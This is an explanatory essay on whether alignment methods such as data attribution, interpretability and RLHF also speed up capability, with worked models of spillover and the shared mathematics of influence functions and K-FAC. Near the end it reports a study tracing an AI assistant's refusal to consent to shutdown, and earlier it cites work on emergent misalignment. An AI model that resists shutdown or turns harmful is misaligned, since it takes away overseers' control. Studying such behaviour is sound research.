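# Can alignment techniques be kept from improving the training of frontier AI models?

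## What would count as separating an alignment technique from capability gains

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or to check whether it does. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, whatever people use it for. The two are hard to separate, and AI safety researchers disagree about whether they can develop and share alignment techniques without helping developers train stronger models.

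Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something a model does, shows the difficulty. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used it for safety in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained an open 7-billion-parameter model further on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were harmful, including some on subjects unrelated to careers. They then scored every example by its estimated contribution to the harmful answers. Retraining without the highest-scoring fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, retraining without the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it.

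Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used the same influence-function equation that Paulo and colleagues later used, but applied it to correct answers instead of harmful ones. The influence scores suggested that hard maths problems helped with both maths and programming, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. Kou and colleagues changed their training set accordingly, and their model's score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a maths competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These gains are modest (AIME24 has 30 problems, so the model solved about three more), but they came from a tool that safety researchers also use to find the sources of bad behaviour. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, go further and recommend using attribution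 to choose pretraining text, provided it beats less compute-intensive selection methods when total compute is equal.

### How a model is trained

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which turn a passage of text into probabilities for the next word or word fragment. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each weight. The simplest training rule moves every weight a small step against its slope:

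w ← w − ηg

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this step on successive batches of text.

A single learning rate works badly when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Take a loss with only two weights, a and b, equal to ½(100a² + b²). Its gradient is (100a, b). If η is above 0.02, each step overshoots the best value of a by more than the last and training diverges. If η is below 0.02, b shrinks by less than 2% a step. Now multiply the gradient by a matrix P that divides its first entry by 100 and leaves the other alone. With η set to 1, both weights reach their best values in one step. Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of training algorithms for language models, gives the general form:

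w ← w − ηPg

In the simplest rule, P is the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient unchanged. The widely used Adam rescales the gradient for each weight separately. Muon, a newer method, treats whole blocks of weights as matrices. Some other methods build P from estimates of curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change.

In the narrow sense, "optimisation" means the work of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. In the wider sense, it also covers everything else that shapes the trained model, including the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use the weights), the data, and the reward (a score for whole answers that many developers use in later stages of training). A spillover, meaning a capability gain that results from work done for alignment, can affect one of these parts without affecting the others. For instance,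 Kou and colleagues' finding concerned the mix of training problems and did not improve the optimiser.

The parts also differ in how much computation improving them can save. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed components of small language models and measured the computation each change saved. Changing the optimiser cut computation by less than a factor of two. Replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the Transformer used in today's language models cut it by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. For better data selection, they cite estimates of up to a factor of three, which they consider highly uncertain. Their models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures may not carry over to frontier systems, but they give a reason to worry more about an alignment finding that suggests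 a new architecture than about one that suggests a new optimiser.

### Interpretability and human feedback

Besides data attribution, two other groups of techniques often come up in this debate. The first is interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, using its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces while processing a text. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable concept, then strengthen or weaken them to see what changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes such an experiment on four open models. Training on harmful material amplified a small set of patterns linked to personas, and adjusting single patterns could raise or lower the rate of harmful behaviour. Developers might use the same kind of knowledge to learn which parts of a model are useful and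 how to build better ones.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses those predictions as a reward to train the first model. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, object that users prefer smarter models, so rewarding a model for matching their preferences over summaries, answers and code also improves its general skill. They call such gains "capabilities externalities", and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a University of Oxford paper, uses nearly the same term with RLHF as its example. Some researchers welcome the overlap. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that advance both, cites RLHF as the most prominent case and encourages capability researchers to take up alignment partly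 because the two overlap.

### Three senses of separation

A technique is separable in content if it gives a capability developer nothing useful. It is separable in effect if it helps both safety and capability, but its benefit to safety exceeds some stated standard. It is separable in use if it could help both, but the people who hold it can limit it to safety work.

Separation in content is the most demanding of these, and whether a technique achieves it depends partly on how capability is defined. The LessWrong essay *some background for reasoning about dual use alignment* treats alignment as itself a type of capability, because a clever system that ignores its user's wishes is useless. No successful alignment technique could meet this standard if capability means anything that makes a model more useful, but some might if it means performance on tasks in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika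 plot the accuracy of image classifiers against their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those they were trained on. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without much effect on accuracy. Separation in content would produce this pattern, although a flat accuracy score cannot rule out every other use a developer might find for a method.

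Data attribution fails the test of content, since Kou and colleagues used it to raise capability, but it can still pass the test of effect. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a public collection of human-written conversations. Its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, rose from 38 to 67, but its "evil" score, which an AI judge assigned, also rose, from about 0.5 to about 2.3. They then used an interpretable direction in the model's activations to rank the conversations, and trained only on the safest 5%. The new model also scored 67 on MTBench, but its evil score was 0.8, so training on the safest conversations gave the same capability as training on all of them, with less harm.

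The same method fails the test of use, because its description is public and anyone with a model and a dataset can apply it for any purpose. An attribution tool would pass this test if a laboratory kept it on an internal system open only to its safety auditors, even though the tool would still be useful to capability developers if they had access. Separation in use therefore depends on access and publication policies, and it can end without any change in the technique.

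### The differential effect

Claiming that a technique is separate in effect requires a measure of its differential effect, which is its safety gain divided by its capability gain. This measure draws on the wider idea of differential technology development, that the order in which technologies arrive can reduce a harm even if all of them arrive eventually. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses low-emission technologies as its model. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a "safety-capabilities ratio" for AI research, and advised researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability as well as on its safety goal. The short LessWrong post *dual useness is a ratio* argues against sorting techniques into safe and unsafe. It describes RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capability technique, and argues that RLHF helps a lot with the alignment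 that a commercial product needs but much less with the alignment that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is undefined when capability does not change, which is the outcome Hendrycks and Mazeika most want, and negative when a technique makes a model safer but weaker. Small gains in both can also produce the same ratio as large gains in both, although the large gains bring stronger models sooner. Researchers therefore need to report both gains alongside the ratio.

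The gains have no common unit either. Capability gains could be measured as compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach and colleagues use. If a new training method needs a third of the computation to match an old one, its gain is three. Safety researchers report the share of harmful answers, a judge's rating, or the accuracy of a detector, and none of these converts into computation. If Kowal and colleagues' judge had marked out of 10 instead of 100, the safety gain would have been a tenth as large, and the ratio would have fallen with it. A ratio above one is therefore not meaningful by itself. Comparing two techniques on the same pair of measures is safer, because a change of scale affects both ratios equally.

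Whether a technique counts as separate from capability gains also depends on the baseline. Kowal and colleagues' best model had an evil score 1.5 points lower than the model they trained on all the data, with no difference in capability. Compared with the model before any of this training, it gained 29 points of capability and had a slightly worse evil score. A twentieth of the data was also enough, which matters to a developer who cares about cost. Whether that saving is due to attribution depends on how well a random twentieth would have done.

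Researchers disagree about baselines even in work that doesn't involve safety. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) found that the advantage of newer optimisers over AdamW, the standard version of Adam, shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found a steady advantage of nearly 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion weights, which disappeared when the researchers scaled settings such as the learning rate incorrectly. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of models can seem to improve exponentially against one reference algorithm and not at all against another. Anyone estimating a spillover faces these same problems and must also measure safety, which is difficult.

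Capability effects are harder to judge over time because most techniques affect capability through what other people later do with them. *some background for reasoning about dual use alignment* compares research to a tree of technologies in which each discovery opens the way to others, so whether a discovery is good on balance depends on who builds on it and in what order. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* distinguishes small improvements to existing methods from discoveries that change the method altogether. Its author doubts that most interpretability research helps with small improvements, because developers can try those faster than they can analyse them, but is less sure about the larger discoveries. A single striking result could draw the rest of the field into interpretability. Testing one model before and after applying a technique cannot measure the counterfactual contribution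 that matters in such a case, which is what would have been missing, or would have come later, without the original work.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability or cost that developers give up to make a model aligned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores on a general test:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after

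If a model's score drops from 70 to 67, the alignment tax is 3. If the score rises from 70 to 72, the tax is −2, and the negative sign marks a spillover. Defining the tax as a signed difference lets experiments determine whether performance falls or rises. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance, which rules out a negative value, and cites losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative.

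The size of the tax depends on the method as well as the goal. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and others tried to make a small model produce less toxic text. Removing the half of the training documents that attribution ranked as contributing most to toxicity cut it by 33%, but worsened perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 21%. Penalising particular words and word fragments during training cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency.

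A positive alignment tax does not rule out spillover, because it measures the effect on only one model. Another developer may still learn something about training the next model from a technique that weakens the one it protects. Test scores also leave out part of the tax, such as computing time. In the experiments of *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the computing time for models with 3 billion or more weights.

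### What the evidence can show

Matlin and colleagues list what evidence each type of claim about training data requires and what that evidence leaves open. The table does the same for claims about separation.

| Kind of evidence | Sense of separation | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and simple models | Effect | Which assumptions make a technique good or bad on balance | Whether the assumptions hold |
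| Shared mathematics | Content | That a safety tool and a training method rest on the same calculation | That anyone trained a better model as a result |
| Traced history of one finding | Content, use | That an alignment result reached a training method | How often this happens, or what would have happened without the result |
| Controlled experiment | Effect | How a technique changes safety and capability scores in particular models | Effects on larger models or on other people's later work |
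| Comparison across models, papers or researchers | Effect | Whether safety and capability tend to rise together | Which of them causes the other, if either does |
| Test of AI research agents | Effect | Whether agents can raise a safety score, and what happens to capability scores | Progress on problems that have no reliable score |
| Attempt at restriction | Use | Whether known users kept to the permitted purpose | Leaks that nobody noticed, or independent rediscovery |

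## Arguments for and against separation, with a simple model of the net effect

The main argument against separation is that people who understand a system can usually improve it. If that holds for AI, an alignment technique that works by explaining a model will also help capability developers, and the better it works, the more it will help them. Researchers have debated this mostly for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its individual parts compute. Their arguments concern training methods in the broad sense, particularly architecture and data, and have little to do with the optimiser.

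### Why better understanding could raise capability

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, describe three ways interpretability research could make models more capable. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might directly make it more capable. A finding about how models work might give other researchers an idea for a better model. Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, because a developer who can check whether a model has learned a concept needs fewer attempts to teach it.

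In April 2023 they knew of no case of the direct route. They knew of two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that their research was motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. They described faster development only as a possibility.

This short record did not reassure them. They thought a tool's potential value for capability is probably proportional to its value for alignment. If so, interpretability had done little for capability because it was not yet good enough to do much for anything. One researcher whose opinion they collected thought alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Developers found current architectures largely by guesswork, so people with that much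 understanding could probably build far better ones. A commenter on the essay compared the theory of neural networks to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs.

*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) applies similar reasoning to timing. Soares supports interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But if the field succeeds enough to affect how AI turns out, Soares expects it to come across serious capability improvements before it makes anyone safe. On this view, years of harmless publication are weak evidence that the next result will be harmless.

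Neither essay demonstrates that the two kinds of value are proportional, and two papers are too few to estimate the relationship. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect the risk to vary with the type of work. They worry most about foundational insights, which could change architectures or training, and less about detection methods such as probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. They consider another example of a known mechanism to be very low risk. A reliable probe for deception could be very valuable for safety, so if they are right about probes, the two kinds of value are not proportional in at least one important case, and that technique might be separable in effect.

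Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most machine learning researchers don't work on alignment, so most readers of a widely published result will care more about capability. A commenter used the same imbalance to argue for publishing, because so few people work on interpretability that a new result speeds up their work by a larger proportion than it speeds up capabilities research.

The arguments for and against separation can both be right, depending on the research result. Suppose there are 10 alignment researchers and 90 capability researchers. A result that saves each group one researcher-year of work is worth 10% of a year's labour in alignment and 1.1% in capability, which favours publication. A result that makes every researcher 1% more productive speeds up both fields by 1%. Alignment would be just as far along when any given level of capability arrives, but that level would arrive sooner.

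### Trial and error, performance costs and measurement

The most common reply is that developers have rarely needed to understand their models. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves attribute most past capability gains to high-level insights combined with trial and error, and others give much of the credit to larger models trained with more computation. This could change. A commenter on Soares's essay reported an argument that trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, which might lead developers to look to interpretability for ideas.

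Making a model easier to interpret can also make it less capable. Stephen Casper, another of the researchers whose views Hobbhahn and Chan collected, listed several methods that tend to have this effect, including dividing a network into modules and forcing its information through a bottleneck. He judged that more interpretable models are usually less capable, with some exceptions. This is good evidence against the direct route. It matters less for tools that analyse a model after training, since these don't change the weights and so don't reduce its performance.

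Other researchers agree with Hendrycks and Mazeika that measuring capability alongside safety can show whether a safety technique also improves capabilities. For instance, methods that make image classifiers resistant to deliberately misleading inputs tend to reduce accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Researchers can also break a goal that mixes safety and capability into parts. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (being confident only as often as one is right) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Accuracy is a capability, but a researcher could work on a model's honesty without making it more knowledgeable.

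Critics of this approach reply that unreliable and dishonest systems are hard to sell, so work on reliability and honesty makes AI products more valuable even if their accuracy doesn't improve. Defenders accept this but think the effect is small compared with that of working on capability directly. The two sides disagree partly because the critics count commercial value as capability. Commercial value does matter for spillover, because revenue pays for larger training runs, and benchmark scores don't measure this effect.

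### Commercial incentives

Some critics suspect that AI companies favour interpretability because it could improve their products. They compare it to the American space programme, which took 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak and used technology similar to that of nuclear missiles. Many of its engineers could see their work as science, and alignment researchers might likewise be helping to build stronger models without intending to. If companies do choose what to fund for this reason, alignment research will shift towards techniques with high spillover.

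Researchers who answered this argument in 2024 thought interpretability was popular for simpler reasons. Its projects are well defined, give quick feedback and are easy to explain to academics, whereas much other alignment research is slow and hard to judge. They also thought companies had more reason to fund RLHF than interpretability, and one of them doubted that anyone had yet used interpretability to make a major capability advance that would not otherwise have happened. The comparison with rockets also has weaknesses, since less than half of the Apollo moon programme's budget went on launch vehicles, and NASA often adapted rockets that the military already had.

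Another participant suggested that interpretability attracts young researchers partly because it teaches skills that well-paid capability jobs also require. Researchers could then take those skills into capability work, a spillover that neither citations nor benchmark scores would show. Incentives can help explain which alignment techniques receive money and staff, but separate evidence is needed to show whether those techniques raise capability.

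### How large the speed-up could be

A simple model helps to show how much these disagreements matter. Let f be the fraction of AI researchers who work on alignment, and let s be the amount that each of them adds to capability, as a share of what a capability researcher adds. Capability researchers make up 1 − f of the total. Compared with their progress alone, spillover from alignment speeds up capability by the fraction

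g = fs/(1 − f)

If a tenth of researchers work on alignment and each contributes 5% as much to capability as a capability researcher, g is 0.1 × 0.05/0.9, or about 0.6%. Progress that would have taken five years (1,826 days) then takes 1,826/(1 + g) days, which is 10 days less. The table gives the results for this value of s and two higher ones.

| Capability contribution of an alignment researcher (s) | Speed-up (g) | Days saved in five years | Days saved if extra researchers add only 0.3 times as much |
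|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 96 | 30 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 183 | 59 |

The last column allows for crowding. In an online debate among safety researchers, one participant guessed that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and are also limited by computing power. The same person estimated that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. That estimate holds if s is below 0.3 with the allowance for crowding, or below 0.09 without it.

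The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has made the same point without giving a number. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay that disputes his reasoning, quotes the view that incidental capability gains from safety research are "a small part of total progress".

Nobody has measured s, and people in this debate seem to have very different values in mind. One commenter on Soares's essay thought it would be worth bringing capability forward by six months over five years if every developer then had good tools for looking inside their models. If a tenth of researchers work on alignment and there is no crowding, a loss of six months implies that s is 1, meaning that an alignment researcher adds as much to capability as someone who works only on capability. The commenter was therefore willing to accept a far larger spillover than the estimate of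 under 1% allows.

The formula also leaves out money and publicity. Critics of RLHF argue that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, helped OpenAI release ChatGPT much sooner, and that ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into AI. Others have replied that the public release caused the excitement. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and kept it for research, with almost no publicity. If so, the spillover came largely from how OpenAI used the technique, which is a matter of separation in use.

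### When the gain outweighs the lost time

Bringing capability forward does harm because of what people would otherwise have done with the time. For each day that alignment researchers work, they complete one day of alignment research and bring advanced AI closer by g days. Let k be the value of one of those lost days, measured in days of present alignment research. On average the work does more good than harm if

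kg < 1

In other words, the alignment progress gained must exceed what the lost days would have produced. When s is 0.05, it does unless a lost day is worth at least 180 days of present work. That threshold falls to 18 days when s is 0.5 and 9 days when s is 1.

A lost day is probably worth more than a present one because it comes off the end of the period, when there should be more alignment researchers and more relevant models to study. The participant who estimated under 1% thought most present safety work was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. If k is 10, spillover cancels about 6% of the benefit of alignment research when s is 0.05 and 56% when s is 0.5. When s is 1, alignment research does more harm than good.

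People outside alignment research could also have used the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that laws, international agreements and cultural institutions take time to develop and that nobody can speed them up at will. Anyone who thinks such responses are essential should choose a higher k.

These figures assume that all alignment research makes some progress on alignment. If only a fifth of it did, the limit on k when s is 0.5 would fall from 18 to 3.6. The argument about incentives would matter most here, since companies that choose projects for their commercial value could both raise s and reduce the share of projects that help with alignment.

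The condition is also less strict than a rule against all spillover. Suppose one project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, while another yields 1 unit of safety and no capability. A researcher avoiding all spillover would choose the second, but the first is better as long as one unit of capability offsets less than 9 units of safety.

### Rare findings and findings that others would make

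The value of s is an average, which can mislead when a few results have most of the effect. Hobbhahn and Chan expect this pattern in both capability and alignment findings. For example, they suggest that a breakthrough in understanding superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units, could lead to an architecture that needs a tenth of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments found a saving of similar scale from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

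If developers would otherwise need two years to save that much computation, a 1% chance of such a breakthrough speeds them up by an expected 7 days, which is most of the 10-day low estimate for the entire alignment field. A 10% chance speeds them up by 73 days. This danger might not show up in the record so far. If one finding in a hundred had a large effect on capability, there would be an 82% chance that none of twenty findings did.

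The same breakthrough could also make models much easier to understand, so heavy tails alone are not an argument against interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan expect less capability gain from a sparse coding scheme, which separates the overlapping concepts so that each one is active only occasionally, than from a fundamental insight into how Transformers work. Two solutions to the same alignment problem could therefore differ considerably in how much they improve capabilities, and researchers may have some choice between them.

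A spillover also matters less if other people would soon have produced it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano making this argument about RLHF. He thought that imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that it was increasingly certain that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. The essay calls such reasoning dangerous and argues that advancing capability does much more harm than it appears to.

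In the model, a speed-up lasts only until others would have made the same discoveries. If alignment researchers speed up capability by 5.6%, but others would have made the same discoveries a year later, the loss over five years is about 20 days instead of 96. The benefit shrinks too, because alignment researchers would also have had the technique a year later. This argument is therefore strongest for a technique whose capability use is obvious but whose safety use others would have overlooked.

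Christiano's argument also depends on AI developing in much the same way whoever does the work. Others doubt this because they see the present reliance on large, general language models as partly a historical accident. If they are right, an early result could change which kind of AI developers build, as well as when they build it.

### Changing the order of development

The idea behind the differential effect predates this debate. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that governments probably cannot prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how quickly different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies.

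Sandbrink and colleagues developed this idea in the 2022 preprint and renamed it in the published version. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024) recommends favouring defensive, safety and substitute technologies over those that increase risk. According to the paper, this approach works only if someone can identify or anticipate a technology's effects and can change when it arrives relative to others. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible.

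The condition about foresight is hard to meet for alignment techniques. The commenter who compared neural networks to quantum mechanics expected researchers to learn which insights favoured alignment only years after publication, once the field had worked out their uses. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, shows that the difficulty is general. A missile shield, which seems defensive, may make a country more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could reduce other risks, and Nielsen suspects that few people would now count that as differential development. He recommends that independent evaluators from varied backgrounds regularly reassess such judgements.

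Bostrom considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them. In AI, a discovery that speeds up alignment and capability research equally may not be neutral, because it still leaves governments and the public less time to prepare.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that the aim is to keep a developer's capability frontier, the highest level of capability it has reached, within its safety range, the highest level it can handle safely. This can be done by extending the range or holding back the frontier. Suppose that, on some common scale, a developer has a frontier of 40 and a safety range of 50. A technique that raises the frontier by 2 and the range by 6 widens the margin from 10 to 14, despite the spillover into capabilities. If it instead raised the frontier by 6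 and the range by 2, the margin would shrink to 6.

However, developers can have different margins, and any of them can use a published technique. A careful developer might use an interpretability method to find and correct dangerous behaviour, while a competitor uses it only to improve performance. The careful developer's margin would grow and the competitor's would shrink, so the industry's average margin could improve even as the most dangerous developer came closer to an accident.

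A wide margin also protects people only if developers know where it ends and are willing to stop there. Carlsmith therefore treats risk evaluation and capability restraint as separate from progress in safety techniques and discusses restraint at length in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

The model treats earlier capability as harmful, but some researchers think alignment depends on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race to build highly capable AI, but they describe two arguments made by supporters of such a race. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models could also do alignment research themselves. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success at AI safety would involve, similarly treats access to frontier technology as necessary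 for much safety work.

If this is right, spillover brings both useful research tools and the danger sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster development also leaves less time to use the tools. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. In the example where spillover speeds up capability progress by 5.6%, they have about 5% less time at each level of capability. Better tools do not make up for this, because under slower development researchers would have the same tools at each level and more time to use them.

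The argument for speed is stronger if progress accelerates early and slows down later. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. Days gained there would be worth far more than days lost beforehand. The participant who gave the estimate of under 1% thought that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because it uses up easy improvements. For example, bringing AI forward by a year now might shorten the total time by only half a year, because slower progress later would add back the other half. If later years are worth twice as much as present ones, the half year gained later would offset the year lost now.

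The evidence for such a slowdown is thin. Another participant said a preliminary look at past advances in AI and other technologies found that large advances had no effect on the later rate of progress. Carlsmith also warns that developers who race towards the sweet spot may not stop when they reach it, and that practising restraint early could make restraint easier later.

Stronger models would also have to help alignment research about as much as they help capability research. Some critics of Carlsmith see no reason to expect this, since companies have stronger incentives to use AI for capability research. In the speed-up model, f would then be alignment's share of all research labour, including work done by AI systems, and it would fall as developers assigned more of those systems to capability research. Spillover would also fall, but mainly because alignment research made up less of the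 total. Carlsmith expects that if capability research can use AI labour and alignment research cannot, developers will soon build systems they cannot control unless they hold back for a long time.

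## Mathematics shared by optimisers and by tools for studying models

Influence functions, one of the main forms of data attribution, use the same calculation as some optimisers. Both multiply a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes a loss's curvature. A better way to do this calculation could help safety researchers trace bad behaviour to its sources in the training data and help developers train models in fewer steps. Beyond the optimiser itself, attribution can guide the choice of training data, and theories that predict what a model will learn can suggest ways to shorten its training.

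### The inverse Hessian

Close to its current weights, a model's loss behaves roughly like a quadratic. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, moving the weights by a small amount d changes the loss by about

gᵀd + ½dᵀHd

where gᵀd means multiplying the matching entries of g and d and adding up the results. If the curvature is positive in every direction, d = −H⁻¹g lowers this expression the most. That gives the second-order update:

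w ← w − ηH⁻¹g

The loss in the earlier example, ½(100a² + b²), has the Hessian diag(100, 1), a matrix with 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its inverse is the matrix P that took both weights to their best values in one step. P turns a gradient of (10, 1) into the step (0.1, 1).

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the overall gradient is zero, and let g now be the gradient of the loss on that one example. Giving the example extra weight ε adds εg to the overall gradient, and the weights have to move by −εH⁻¹g to bring it back to zero. Let q be the gradient of the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. For each unit of extra weight, the behaviour changes by

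−qᵀH⁻¹g

The sign flips if the researcher asks about removing the example instead of adding it. The table omits the sign and shows scores for two training examples with a query gradient of (1, 1).

| Example's gradient | Score without curvature | Score with H⁻¹ | Score with H⁻¹ and damping of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The first example appears ten times as influential as the second when curvature is ignored, but including H⁻¹ reverses the ranking. The first example has a larger gradient, but it points in a direction where a tiny movement sharply raises the loss on the rest of the data, so the trained weights would hardly change.

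The last column shows a complication in real networks. Their Hessians often have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore replaced H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and added a constant to each diagonal entry. This is called damping, and second-order optimisers commonly use it for the same reason. In the example, damping of 100 restores the original ranking, so this setting can determine which training data is ranked as most responsible.

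With these changes, the score estimates the effect of training the finished model a little more on the example, with a penalty for changing its weights or its other predictions. It originally estimated the effect of retraining from scratch.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC) makes the calculation practical. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to train neural networks faster. In 2023, a study with Grosse as first author used a refined version for attribution in language models with up to 52 billion weights, so in this case the transfer was first from optimisation to safety.

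K-FAC begins by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves a separate curvature matrix for each layer. Within a layer, the gradient for a single weight is the product of two numbers: the input that the weight multiplies, and the slope of the loss with respect to the output that the weight feeds. The layer's curvature is an average over products of these gradients. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output slopes are statistically independent, so it can average them separately:

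G ≈ A ⊗ S

Here G is the layer's curvature, A holds the average products of pairs of inputs, and S holds the average products of pairs of output slopes. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a computer only has to invert the two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 256 trillion entries with two of 16 million each. If V is a gradient arranged in the same shape as the layer's weights, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

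K-FAC's assumption of independence introduces errors. For example, a layer with one input and one output might have an input of 2 and a slope of 1 half the time, and an input of 1 and a slope of 2 the other half. The gradient is always 2, so the true curvature is 4. K-FAC averages the squared inputs and the squared slopes separately, gets 2.5 for each, and multiplies them to estimate the curvature as 6.25.

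Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, reduces this error. It keeps the directions that K-FAC finds in the space of weights, but measures the average squared gradient along each one instead of calculating it from A and S. The small example has only one direction, so EK-FAC gets the correct answer of 4. In a real layer the directions themselves may be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them. EK-FAC also began as an optimisation method, in 2018.

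Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC once for each model they studied. For each query, they multiplied q by the inverse curvature and compared the result with the gradient of each candidate training passage. EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older method that can need thousands of steps for each query, and it was orders of magnitude faster. Computing the gradients of the training passages then took the most compute. Doing this for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining the model, so the researchers searched only part of the data and used each gradient for dozens of queries.

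One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages mostly just shared short phrases with the refusal. In the 52-billion-weight model, they shared its theme, and the top passage came from a story about a spaceship computer named Hal. Across several similar queries, the most influential passages described or gave examples of similar behaviour, which suggested that the model was imitating its training data rather than planning.

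### Better curvature estimates

Attribution researchers now have their own reasons to improve these approximations. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether better approximations improve attribution. They trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits and scored the training examples with the full Hessian and with four successively rougher approximations. They then retrained the networks on random subsets of the data, about 5,000 times for each setting, and compared the effects predicted by the scores with the real ones.

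More accurate curvature generally gave better attribution. EK-FAC did better than K-FAC, and versions that avoided the independence assumption did better still. But the largest errors in curvature did not always reduce attribution quality the most. After 10 passes through the data, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 60% of the total error in curvature but only 18% of the loss in attribution quality, while replacing the full Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 4% of the error and 72% of the loss in quality. After 1,000 passes, the Gauss-Newton replacement accounted for only 5% of the loss in quality, and the methods performed more alike.

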